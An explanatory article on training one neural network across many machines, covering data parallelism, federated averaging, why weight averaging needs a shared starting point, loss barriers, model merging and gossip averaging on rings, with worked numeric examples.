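# Decentralised training of neural networks and why it needs agreement on a shared model

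## How a neural network is trained on many machines

Decentralised training means training one neural network on computers that are far apart, work without a central coordinator, or belong to different owners. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its architecture is the plan of the formula, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. The networks behind chatbots have billions or trillions of weights. Developers train them on thousands of chips at once, normally in one building, connected by a fast private network and controlled by one company. How far a training run can depart from this arrangement depends on what the chips have to send each other.

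### One training step

A network with a single weight, w, predicts y from x by the formula y = w × x. If w is currently 1 and a training example has x = 2 and the correct answer 6, the network predicts 2. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, a common choice, the loss here is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight rises. For squared error it is 2x(wx − y), here −16. Because the gradient is negative, raising w slightly reduces the loss, so the training program raises w by 16 times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, this training step moves w from 1 to 1.8, and the loss on this example drops from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

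A language model is trained the same way, but with far more numbers. It reads text as tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and predicts the next token at every position. The program scores the predictions, and a backward pass through the network computes a gradient for each weight. Developers typically collect gradients over a batch of one to ten million tokens before changing the weights, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026). A rule called the optimizer then uses the result to compute new weights, often keeping running averages of earlier gradients as well. The full gradient has one entry per weight, so it is as large as the model itself.

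A single chip is too slow and has too little memory to train a large neural network. Avesani and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2, about 128 million weights, at 105,000 tokens a second on one graphics processor (GPU). They estimate that training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take one GPU more than three years. Mehta (2026) calculates in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* that training a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1,120 gigabytes of memory to hold the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records, while the GPUs in the comparison have 80 gigabytes each.

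### Data parallelism

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every worker, which may be one chip, a cluster or a whole data centre, holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica. Each worker computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients, and each applies the average to its replica before any worker starts the next step. If the model is too big for one chip, the worker is a group of chips that split the model. These chips need very fast links because they exchange intermediate results during each step.

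Give the one-weight network two workers, both at w = 1. Worker A has the example x = 1, y = 3 and gets a gradient of −4. Worker B has x = 2, y = 6 and gets −16. The average is −10, both workers move w to 1.5, and their replicas are identical again. A single machine with both examples would have taken the mean of the two squared errors as its loss. The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, so it too would have found −10 and moved to 1.5. With N workers and equal shares of the batch the rule is

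G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where each g is one worker's average gradient over its own examples, and G is exactly the gradient of the whole batch. In a small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the averaged gradient from four shares of a batch agreed with the single-device gradient, for every weight, to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. That is rounding error.

The equality holds only if every g comes from the same weights. Suppose worker B is at w = 2 while A is still at 1. B's gradient is then −8 and the average is −6, which is wrong for both workers because the true gradient over both examples is −10 at w = 1 and −5 at w = 2. Since all workers apply the same averaged update, replicas that start equal stay equal, and any difference between them remains. Here A and B both add 0.3 and finish at 1.3 and 2.3, still 1 apart.

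Mehta proves that a distributed run passes through the same sequence of weights as a run on one device if and only if two conditions hold. The gradient at each step must be the mean over the whole batch, taken at the current weights, and all devices must hold identical values in identical number formats. The proof assumes that all devices start from the same weights, that the arithmetic is deterministic, and that every device finishes a step before any device begins the next. It is a short induction over steps, since the same weights and the same averaged gradient produce the same updated weights. Mehta also lists ways the two runs can come to differ, including a worker failing to contribute, two workers processing the same example, and a device computing with outdated weights.

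Standard software enforces these conditions. PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), the design note for a widely used training tool, describes how one process sends its weights to all the others at the start. The replicas then stay synchronised because they receive the same averaged gradient at every step. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PyTorch Distributed*, explain why the tool averages gradients instead of weights. Workers could take several steps alone (local steps) and then average their weights, but this is a different computation. In the example above, two steps alone followed by an average give 1.83, while two synchronised steps give 1.875. Li and colleagues warn that the difference can be large and can hurt accuracy when the optimizer uses past gradients.

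Workers must wait for one another if the average is to be exact. The averaging operation, all-reduce, takes an array of the same size from each worker and cannot start until all of them have joined, so one dead chip can hold up thousands. Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, even though it used hardware built for the purpose. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training language models over the internet, takes this figure from Meta's own account.

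Training on many machines also requires sending a lot of data between them. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs train the 128-million-weight model. For a single update, each GPU processes 65,536 tokens, or 524,288 in all (about four copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*), and then contributes a gradient of 256 megabytes, at two bytes per weight. A data centre's network can handle this easily. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, sending the gradient would take more than half a minute, and this model is tiny by present standards.

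### Three meanings of "decentralised"

Researchers call training "decentralised" when it differs from the one-building, one-owner arrangement in any of three ways, which can occur separately.

Sometimes the only difficulty is that the machines are far apart. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes both examples and estimates that a much bigger run of this kind would need 23 sites in the eastern United States, 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, and a capacity of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites. The sites could then exchange a full gradient in about 220 milliseconds, while each training step would take nearly five seconds of computing. The network would cost about $410 million,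 less than 1% of the cost of the data centres. For a company that can afford its own cable, distance alone is not a major obstacle, and data parallelism can stay exact.

"Decentralised" can also mean that no central coordinator runs the training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of centre that a run might do without: a server through which all the updates pass, and an organisation that assigns work to the chips and monitors them. In a peer-to-peer network the workers exchange updates directly, sometimes with only a few neighbours each (gossip averaging), so the run needs no central server but can still have an organisation in charge. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had become fully decentralised.

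"Decentralised" can also mean that the machines belong to many parties. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this community-driven decentralisation, and uses "organisational" for the kind in which one rich company connects its own clusters. A run with many owners may still restrict who can join. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on machines on different continents, but only approved participants could take part. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run for a 72-billion-weight model that had no list of approved participants.

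Kryś and colleagues would like to reserve "distributed" for many sites with one coordinator, and "decentralised" for community machines without a coordinator. Others use the words differently. Epoch AI, for example, describes 23 sites as "decentralized" although a single company would own them all. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, find no definition that holds across computer science, and propose that anyone who uses the word should state what it is relative to, such as ownership or authority. In federated learning, a central server combines updates from phones or other clients that keep their data to themselves. The machines are scattered and often have many owners, and researchers commonly call the method decentralised although the server coordinates it.

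### What a full exchange costs over the internet

Dedicated fibre is out of reach for volunteers and small laboratories, who have to make do with ordinary connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts numbers on the gap. Take a model like DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company of that name, with 671 billion weights. At every update a worker has to send a gradient with 671 billion entries and receive the combined one back. At 32 bits per entry that makes

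2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.

At a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits a second, the exchange takes about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

By the same calculation, the largest model that a 60-megabit line could synchronise in ten minutes has about 600 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Dong and colleagues put the links between community machines at under 10 gigabits a second, and even at that ceiling the 235,000 exchanges would take some 32 years. Using 8 bits per entry instead of 32 would still leave the home connection needing more than a thousand years. Methods for training over ordinary connections therefore aim to send less data and to send it less often. With either change, the result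 no longer exactly matches training on a single machine, so these methods depend on how far the replicas can drift before their average stops being useful.

### What the participants have to agree on

Data parallelism depends on a shared model, meaning one architecture and one set of weights that all participants start from and keep returning to. Within one company, the operator decides everything about the model before the run begins. Participants who are far apart, or who answer to different owners, may have to agree on five things.

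1. The architecture. An average needs arrays of the same size, with each position playing the same part in every replica. This includes the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build it before training and then leave it alone. The model stores one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per row, the table alone holds 38 million weights. If row 4,021 belongs to "river" in one replica and to "tax" in another, their average is useless even though the tables match in size.

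2. The starting weights. In PyTorch one process copies its own to everyone. Separate organisations need somebody to publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and everyone else has to load precisely that one.

3. The rule for combining updates. A plain mean is exact only when the shares of data are equal. A site that processes three times as many examples should count three times as much. The participants also have to use the same number format, and under schemes that send less they have to settle what to leave out and how often to meet.

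4. Which version is current. In lockstep training the question hardly arises, since nobody moves on until all have finished. Once workers run at different speeds or drop out and return, some of them will deliver stale updates, computed from older weights than the ones to which the others would now apply them. The participants then need a way to tell, and a policy on whether to use such an update or throw it away.

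5. Who decides. Somebody has to choose the architecture and the data, admit or refuse newcomers, and say when the run is over. In a company this is a manager's job. A run that lets anyone join can move part of it into software, for instance an automatic check on whether a stranger's update is honest work, but somebody still has to write the software and pick the model that it trains.

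## Averaging two networks with and without a common starting point

The rule that participants must load the same starting weights comes from an experiment with two very small networks. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues separately trained two networks of the same architecture on different images of handwritten digits, then averaged their weights. The average worked only if the two networks had started from the same random weights.

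### The experiment

Each network had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 200 units, and 199,210 weights in all. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Each network trained on a separate set of 600 images, going through them 20 times in batches of 50. That makes 240 updates, roughly the point at which such a network starts to fit its own images at the expense of all others.

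McMahan and colleagues then mixed the two sets of weights in 50 different proportions and measured the loss of every mixture on the whole training set. The two original networks, each trained on only 600 images, had about the same loss. The half-and-half mixture had a far higher loss than either network when they had started from different random weights, but a much lower loss than either when they had started from the same random weights.

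### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, coined the name federated learning for training models on what people type and photograph on their phones. A phone's processor can get through the phone's own small store of data quickly. Its connection is the bottleneck, since it uploads a megabyte a second at best and the phone may be available only a few times a day. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each phone do more work between exchanges. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

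1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of passes, updating the weights after every small batch.
3. Each phone sends its new weights back, but not its data.
4. The server averages the weights it receives, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

Larger shares of data again count for more: if phone k has n_k examples out of n in total, the new weights are

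w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K.

If every phone makes a single update on all its data, this is ordinary data parallelism, because averaging the weights after one step from a common point gives the same result as averaging the gradients and then taking the step. With more updates the copies drift apart, and in general their average can be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues expected it to be good because all the phones start each round from the same weights, as the two networks did in the half of the experiment where averaging worked.

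Before McMahan and colleagues, other groups had averaged separately trained copies of a network, for example in speech recognition, but they did so inside data centres, with at most 16 workers and evenly spread data. McMahan and colleagues tested the method on simulated phones and counted the rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

| Task | How the data was spread | Rounds with one update each | Rounds with federated averaging |
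|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits, 99% accuracy | Evenly | 626 | 18 |
| Recognising digits, 99% accuracy | Two digits per phone, mostly | 483 | 173 |
| Predicting the next letter in Shakespeare, 54% accuracy | Evenly | 2,488 | 192 |
| Predicting the next letter in Shakespeare, 54% accuracy | One speaking role per phone | 3,906 | 41 |

In the digit runs shown here, each phone made 1,200 updates per round. The gain was smallest when most phones held only two of the ten digits, and some settings then did worse than the baseline. With five updates per round, each on all of a phone's data, the network took 1,000 rounds instead of 483. On Shakespeare, training sometimes stalled or diverged when the phones made very many passes over their data between exchanges. In the largest test, on 10 million social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, federated averaging cut the number of rounds from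 820 to 35.

### Why the order of the units matters

The two networks with different starts were about equally good, so neither of them was the cause of the failure. The trouble is that the units in a layer have no natural order, and a weight average assumes one. A network with two units is enough to show this:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x)

Let network A have w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1). For x = 3, the first unit produces ReLU(3) = 3 and the second produces ReLU(−3) = 0, so the output is 1×3 + (−1)×0 = 3. For x = −3, only the second unit is active, and the output is −3. Network A returns its input for every x. Network B is A with its two units swapped, so w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and it gives the same output as A for every input. The first weight is 1 in A and −1 in B, so its average is 0. The other three weights also average to 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every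 input.

Uneven mixtures fail too. If A's share is λ and B's is 1 − λ, the output is (2λ − 1)²·x. A mixture that is three quarters A returns 0.75 for x = 3.

Two copies of A can drift slightly during training, with w₁ moving from 1 to 1.2 in one and to 0.8 in the other. For x = 3, they return 3.6 and 2.4. Averaging their weights gives w₁ = 1 again, and the averaged network returns 3, which is better than either. The first unit still has the same function in both copies, so averaging preserves that function while cancelling the errors.

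The units in a layer of n can be ordered in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the orderings of different layers can be combined freely. For McMahan's digit network the count is (200!)², a number with 750 digits. All these arrangements compute the same function, and random starting weights in effect pick one by chance. Song and Zheng (2026) argue in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that a shared start removes the ambiguity because it gives each unit a role before the copies diverge. The problem also occurs in full-sized networks. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that mixing two reordered copies of one trained network usually gives a high loss, although the copies compute the same function.

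Two networks can differ in more than the order of their units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on matching the units of separately trained networks, gives an example of two tiny networks that solve the same task perfectly but cannot be usefully averaged, however their units are reordered.

### The loss barrier

To compare cases, researchers measure how far the loss rises on the straight line between two sets of weights. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, give the usual definition. For weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all shares λ from 0 to 1, of

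loss(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λ·loss(θ_A) + (1 − λ)·loss(θ_B)].

The first term is the loss of the mixture, and the bracket is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one network to the other. In the two-unit example, with x = 3, a correct answer of 3 and squared error, both networks have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 9, so the barrier is 9. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and their average is about as good as they are. Some papers subtract the mean of the two losses, or the higher one, instead of the bracket, which makes no difference when the two networks have equal loss.

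### How much training must be shared

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how long a network must train before two copies of it can train separately and still be averaged without a large rise in error. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. Then they averaged the weights of the finished copies in 30 different proportions. They called the network stable from step k if none of these averages had an error rate more than two percentage points above the mean error rate of the two copies. Each result is the mean of nine such comparisons.

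With k = 0 the copies share only their random starting weights. Only LeNet, a digit recogniser with 266,000 weights, was stable in this case. For the other networks, all built for harder images, the error midway between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. These networks became stable on test images when the copies shared some training first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-20 needed 2,000 shared steps, or 3% of its training, and VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, which is much larger, Inception-v3 needed 16% and ResNet-50 needed 20%. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

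Frankle and colleagues got the same results with the two CIFAR-10 networks when they gave every pair of copies a full-length training run, whatever the value of k. This suggests that the results were not simply due to late copies having less time left to drift apart.

The digit network in McMahan's experiment was about as small as LeNet, and networks of that kind can be averaged after separate training if they start from the same random weights. Larger networks that are trained separately to the end need a period of shared training first. Federated averaging avoids this requirement because it averages the copies after every round. Repeated averaging of this kind can even make replicas with different starting points mergeable.

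The two papers introduced the idea that networks can be averaged if they share a start, and later work has mostly tested how far it holds. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removed the random differences in the data by training two copies of ResNet-20 on the same images in the same order, after changing one copy very slightly. Changing a single weight at the very start produced a large barrier by the end of training. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way into training had much less effect. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they concede that a better search might find an order that works. So the order of units explains why networks with different starts cannot be averaged, but apparently not why averaging can also fail for two copies with the same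 start.

### Language models

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) provides a direct comparison for language models, although the experiment was designed to study what a single passage of text does to a training run. Speck and Shepard trained 32 models of 124 million weights from eight random starts. Between models with different starts, the average barrier was 4.93. The loss rose from about 3.2 at both ends to about 8.1 in the middle, which means that the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 25 to about 1 in 3,300. Other pairs trained identically for the first 199 of 9,536 steps, then received a single batch in which one of the 256 rows of text differed. Their barrier was 0.15. This is a mild test because both copies saw the same text in the same order after that row, whereas workers in a decentralised run see different text throughout.

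Increasing model size does not remove the problem. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged independently trained models from the Pythia family and found barriers of 9.89 at 14 million weights and 4.60 at a billion, although methods that first realign the two models bring the barriers below 1. Width can help in small networks. Ito and colleagues made image classifiers 16 to 32 times wider than usual and could then average independently trained ones with little loss of accuracy, without reordering.

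Shared starting weights are common because companies publish finished language models that others then train further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Song and Zheng consider the shared pretrained weights the main reason fine-tuned models can so often be averaged. In every known success listed in *Self-Soupervision* (2026), a paper on averaging image models, the models also started from the same weights.

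But a shared start guarantees less for language models than the image results suggest. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining produced the highest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, a more recent language model, on maths problems also showed that longer pretraining can make copies less stable. And a low barrier only keeps the average from being worse than the networks it combines. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compares merging methods on four model families, with twelve fine-tuned descendants of each base model. Only task arithmetic, which adds the changes made by fine-tuning to the base model's weights, reliably beat both the base model and every descendant. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that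 merging reduced performance less on tasks the base model already did well than on tasks it did badly.

### A bound on the damage, and its limits

Song and Zheng's survey includes a formula for the worst that averaging can do. Let ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ be the straight-line distance between two sets of weights (square the difference at each weight, add up the squares, take the root). Let S be the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the weights move. Then

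loss(average) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (S/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

If the two models are a distance d apart, each lies d/2 from their average, in opposite directions. Moving from the average to either model changes the loss by an amount that depends on the slope at the average, plus or minus a curvature term of at most (S/2)(d/2)², which is Sd²/8. Because the directions are opposite, the slope terms cancel in the mean of the two models' losses. The average model's loss can therefore exceed that mean by at most Sd²/8.

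Halving the distance therefore cuts the possible damage to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so two descendants of one model stay close together and the bound allows little damage. Song and Zheng state the result for models that share a pretrained start and have nearly finished training, but the derivation needs neither condition. A common start matters only because it keeps d small. The same inequality applies to replicas in the middle of training, which is a reason to synchronise them before they move far apart.

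The bound is a much weaker guide to actual models, because the true barrier can be far below it. In the two-unit example, A and B are a distance of 4 apart and the curvature on the line between them reaches 18, so the bound allows a rise of 36, but the actual rise is 9. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the copies that shared 199 steps ended up 235 apart, against 533 for models with different starts. If the curvature were the same for both, the bound for the copies would be about a fifth of the bound for the models with different starts, but the measured barrier was 3% as high. Kwok and colleagues found a close relation between distance and barrier in image classifiers but little or none in fine-tuned language models.

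Part of the reason is that distance also counts differences that do not matter. A and B are the same function but are 4 apart. Another difficulty is that S has to cover the sharpest bend in the loss anywhere between the two models. Without a value for S, the formula gives no number and shows only that the models should stay close. Song and Zheng list finding efficient ways to estimate such properties of the loss as an unsolved problem.

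The left-hand side can also be misleading when the two models have different specialities. Suppose that on medical questions a medical model has a loss of 1 and a legal model has a loss of 3. An average with a loss of 2 easily satisfies the bound but is a much worse medical model than the original. The bound also doesn't explain why fine-tuned language models with billions of weights so often remain connected after training on different tasks. Song and Zheng list that as an open question, along with why larger models seem to merge more easily.

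## Gossip training, in which machines average only with their neighbours

Federated averaging keeps replicas close together by passing all of them through one server. Gossip training has no server. Each worker averages its weights with a few other workers, its neighbours, and no machine needs the average of the whole group during training. The replicas almost never match exactly. Whether the method works depends on how quickly the averaging spreads through the group and how much disagreement between replicas training tolerates.

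### Averaging on a ring

Four workers, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so A's neighbours are B and D. Each worker holds a single weight, and in every round it replaces that weight with the mean of its own and its two neighbours' weights.

| | A | B | C | D | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| After 1 round | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.15 |
| After 2 rounds | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.38 |
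| After 3 rounds | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 2.07 | 0.13 |

A's weight of 8 has no effect on C in the first round, because C exchanges weights only with B and D. The average of the four weights stays at 2 throughout, because each worker keeps a third of its weight and sends a third to each of its two neighbours, which leaves the total unchanged.

The last column is the consensus distance, the usual measure of how far replicas lie from their common average x̄. For n workers with weights x₁ to x_n it is

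Ξ = √[(‖x₁ − x̄‖² + … + ‖x_n − x̄‖²) / n].

On this ring it shrinks to a third in every round.

A table called the mixing matrix, W, records who averages with whom. The entry in row i and column j is the share of worker j's weights in worker i's new weights. For the ring of four it is

```
        A    B    C    D
  A    1/3  1/3   0   1/3
  B    1/3  1/3  1/3   0
  C     0   1/3  1/3  1/3
  D    1/3   0   1/3  1/3
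```

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so each worker computes a weighted average. Each column also adds up to 1, so averaging with neighbours doesn't change the group's average. For four workers, exact averaging, as in data parallelism, corresponds to a matrix with 1/4 in every position.

### Why large rings are slow

Some patterns of disagreement shrink more slowly than others. On the ring of four, one round turns the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) into (⅓, 0, −⅓, 0), and (1, −1, 1, −1) into (−⅓, ⅓, −⅓, ⅓). Patterns like these, which a round only rescales, are called eigenvectors of W, and the multipliers, here ⅓ and −⅓, are their eigenvalues. Full agreement has the eigenvalue 1, because averaging equal weights changes nothing. If λ is the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, the spectral gap is 1 − λ, the fraction of the slowest-shrinking disagreement that one round removes.

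In a ring of n workers, where each worker gives a weight of one third to its own model and to each of its two neighbours' models, λ = (1 + 2cos(360°/n))/3. The gap between λ and 1 shrinks quickly as the ring grows.

| Workers on the ring | Spectral gap | Rounds to cut the most stubborn disagreement to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.051 | 45 |
| 32 | 0.013 | 179 |
| 64 | 0.003 | 717 |

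Doubling the number of workers in a large ring roughly quadruples the rounds of averaging they need to reach agreement. Differences take longest to even out when the weights vary gradually around the ring, from high on one side to low on the other. Each worker then has almost the same weight as its neighbours, so averaging with them changes it very little. Changes also take time to travel around the ring. In a ring of 64, a change in one worker's weight takes 32 rounds to reach the worker opposite.

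Long-distance links help workers reach agreement much faster. In an exponential graph, each worker exchanges weights with the workers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away. Workers can also pair up at random in every round. If each pair averages its weights, the squared consensus distance falls by slightly more than half per round on average, whether there are eight workers or a thousand.

### Gossip during training

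Control engineers had studied this kind of averaging for years, and people who trained neural networks saw it as a compromise for machines without a central connection. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, argued that it could be faster even where a central connection was available.

In their method, all workers start from the same weights. At each step, worker i updates its weights by the rule

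xᵢ(new) = Wᵢ₁·x₁ + Wᵢ₂·x₂ + … + Wᵢₙ·x_n − γ·gᵢ

where γ is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient on worker i's own data, at the weights it held before averaging. Because the gradient uses the old weights, the worker can compute it while the neighbours' weights arrive. If the exchange takes less time than the gradient, communication costs no time at all.

Adding up the update rule over all workers shows that mixing does not change the average of their weights. Each step therefore moves that average by −γ times the mean of the gradients, exactly as in data parallelism. The only difference is that each worker computes its gradient at slightly different weights, which introduces an error whose size depends on the consensus distance.

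A central server's traffic grows with the number of workers. In gossip training on a ring, each worker exchanges weights with only two neighbours, however many workers there are. All-reduce also avoids the central bottleneck, but it needs more messages, which slows training when each message takes a long time to arrive.

Lian and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with up to 112 GPUs. On a fast network, gossip, a central server and all-reduce ran at similar speeds. When they throttled the bandwidth or added delay, gossip became up to ten times faster than the alternatives, and its progress per epoch (pass through the data) was about the same, even with 112 GPUs. They also trained ResNet-32 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using up to 16 machines connected by cheap gigabit Ethernet. One machine needed about 80 epochs to reach a training loss of 0.2. Four machines needed 20, eight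 needed 10 and 16 needed 5, and an epoch took 3% longer than on a single machine. The final test errors were between 7.15% and 7.46%, against the network's published 7.51%.

Lian and colleagues added links to the 16-machine ring, connecting each machine to the one farthest away, because they found that this improved convergence. If each machine gave equal weight to the four models it then averaged, the slowest-shrinking disagreement would fall to a tenth in 15 rounds instead of 45. The near-perfect speed-up at 16 machines is therefore weak evidence of how large rings would perform.

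Their theorem concerns the gradient of the loss f at the group's average model. Let f₀ be the starting loss, f* the lowest possible loss, σ the noise from sampling data, and S the greatest curvature, as in the formula for the damage from averaging. Then, after enough steps K, the mean squared size of that gradient over the run is at most

8(f₀ − f*)S/K + (8f₀ − 8f* + 4S)σ/√(Kn).

Training with exact averaging has the same rate. In a long run the second term dominates. It depends on K times n, so doubling the number of workers halves the number of steps needed. The theorem guarantees a small gradient, meaning that the loss is nearly level at the average model, but it does not guarantee a low loss or good results on new data.

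On a ring of n workers, the guarantee holds only after a large number of steps, K. The required K grows with n⁵ divided by the square of the spectral gap if all workers sample from the same data, or by its fourth power if each has its own share. The gap shrinks like 1/n², so K must grow like n⁹ with common data and like n¹³ with separate shares. Doubling the ring therefore multiplies the required steps by 512 or 8,192. For 16 workers, n⁹ is already about 69 billion, so unless the constants are very small, the guarantee covers no practical run. Lian and colleagues thought these limits could be improved, and their experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

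### How much disagreement training tolerates

In *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with one round of ring averaging per step and compared the test accuracy with that of exact averaging. Ring averaging was less accurate, and the gap grew with the number of workers, from 0.5 percentage points with 16 (92.4% against 92.9%) to 1.0 with 32 and 3.1 with 64 (89.6% against 92.7%).

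They explain the loss by the consensus distance, and prove that gossip can match the rate of exact averaging, with equally large learning rates, if at every step

Ξ² ≤ γσ²/(Sn) + ‖∇f(x̄)‖²/(8S²).

The last term limits the gradient error that disagreement causes. A replica's gradient can differ from the gradient at the average model by at most S times the distance between the two models. If Ξ² is below ‖∇f(x̄)‖²/(8S²), the squared error from disagreement is at most an eighth of the squared gradient, so the group still moves in a useful direction. The other term allows some extra disagreement because sampling the data already makes gradients noisy. The threshold does not depend on the shape of the network, so a ring and an exponential graph can tolerate the same disagreement, but the ring needs more rounds to reduce disagreement to that level.

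Nobody can calculate the threshold for a real network because S and σ are unknown, so Kong and colleagues searched for it by experiment. They divided the learning rate by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters, splitting the run into three phases. In each experiment, the workers gossiped during one phase, with extra rounds to hold the disagreement to a chosen level, and used exact averaging in the other two. The table gives the test accuracy for 32 workers. Exact averaging in all three phases reached 92.82%.

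| Disagreement, relative to ordinary ring gossip | Gossip in phase 1 only | Gossip in phase 2 only | Gossip in phase 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.78% | 93.04% | 92.60% |
| Half | 92.36% | 92.99% | 92.82% |
| A quarter | 92.74% | 92.87% | 92.85% |

Disagreement between machines did the most harm in the first phase. Reducing it to a quarter of its usual level recovered nearly all the accuracy, and reducing it further to an eighth or a sixteenth brought no clear gain. With disagreement at its usual level, extending the first phase from 150 to 250 epochs did not recover the lost accuracy. In the middle phase, accuracy was slightly better with more disagreement, which Kong and colleagues attribute to useful noise. That gain is about as large as the variation between runs, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the first-phase loss.

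The formula allows more disagreement early in training, when gradients are large, which seems to contradict the table. But the learning rate is also highest then, and large steps push the replicas apart faster than averaging on a ring can bring them together. Once the learning rate falls, ordinary gossip can keep the replicas within the threshold. Kong and colleagues held disagreement to a quarter in the first phase, then used ordinary gossip on the ring, and reached 92.81%, practically the same as exact averaging.

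Measuring the consensus distance exactly requires averaging the weights of all workers, which gossip training avoids. Kong and colleagues instead had each worker measure how far its weights moved when it averaged with its neighbours. The workers pooled only these numbers, one from each, to get an upper limit on the true distance. In the tests, using this limit worked about as well as using the exact distance. Kong and colleagues also found that a quarter of the usual disagreement was enough for a small translation model. All these experiments used evenly shuffled data, and they expected control to matter more with uneven data.

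### One merge at the end

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on uneven data with far less communication between workers. In the main experiments, 32 workers trained image classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures. Each worker had 4,096 pictures, mostly from a few classes. Training ran for 300 rounds of 100 local steps. In each round, a worker had a 0.2 probability of averaging its weights with one random peer, so it made about 60 exchanges in 30,000 steps. After the last round, all the workers averaged their weights once.

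Before that final merge, the replicas did about as badly on pictures from the whole set of classes as replicas that had never communicated. The merged model did far better and came close to federated averaging. By Zhu and colleagues' formula for communication volume, each worker sends the equivalent of about 62 copies of the model in the whole run, compared with 600 for exact averaging in every round.

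They also checked whether the replicas could be merged earlier in training. In a run with 16 workers on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they averaged all the replicas after every round without giving the result back to the workers. When the workers had occasional contact, this average was more accurate than the individual replicas throughout. When the workers had no contact, the average's accuracy stayed near zero, although the individual replicas were about as good as those that had occasional contact.

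This held even though the workers started from different random weights in most of the experiments, including those that trained ResNet-18 from scratch. In McMahan's experiment, two networks with different random starts could not be averaged, because their units had ended up in different orders. Zhu and colleagues found that occasional averaging was enough, without reordering any units.

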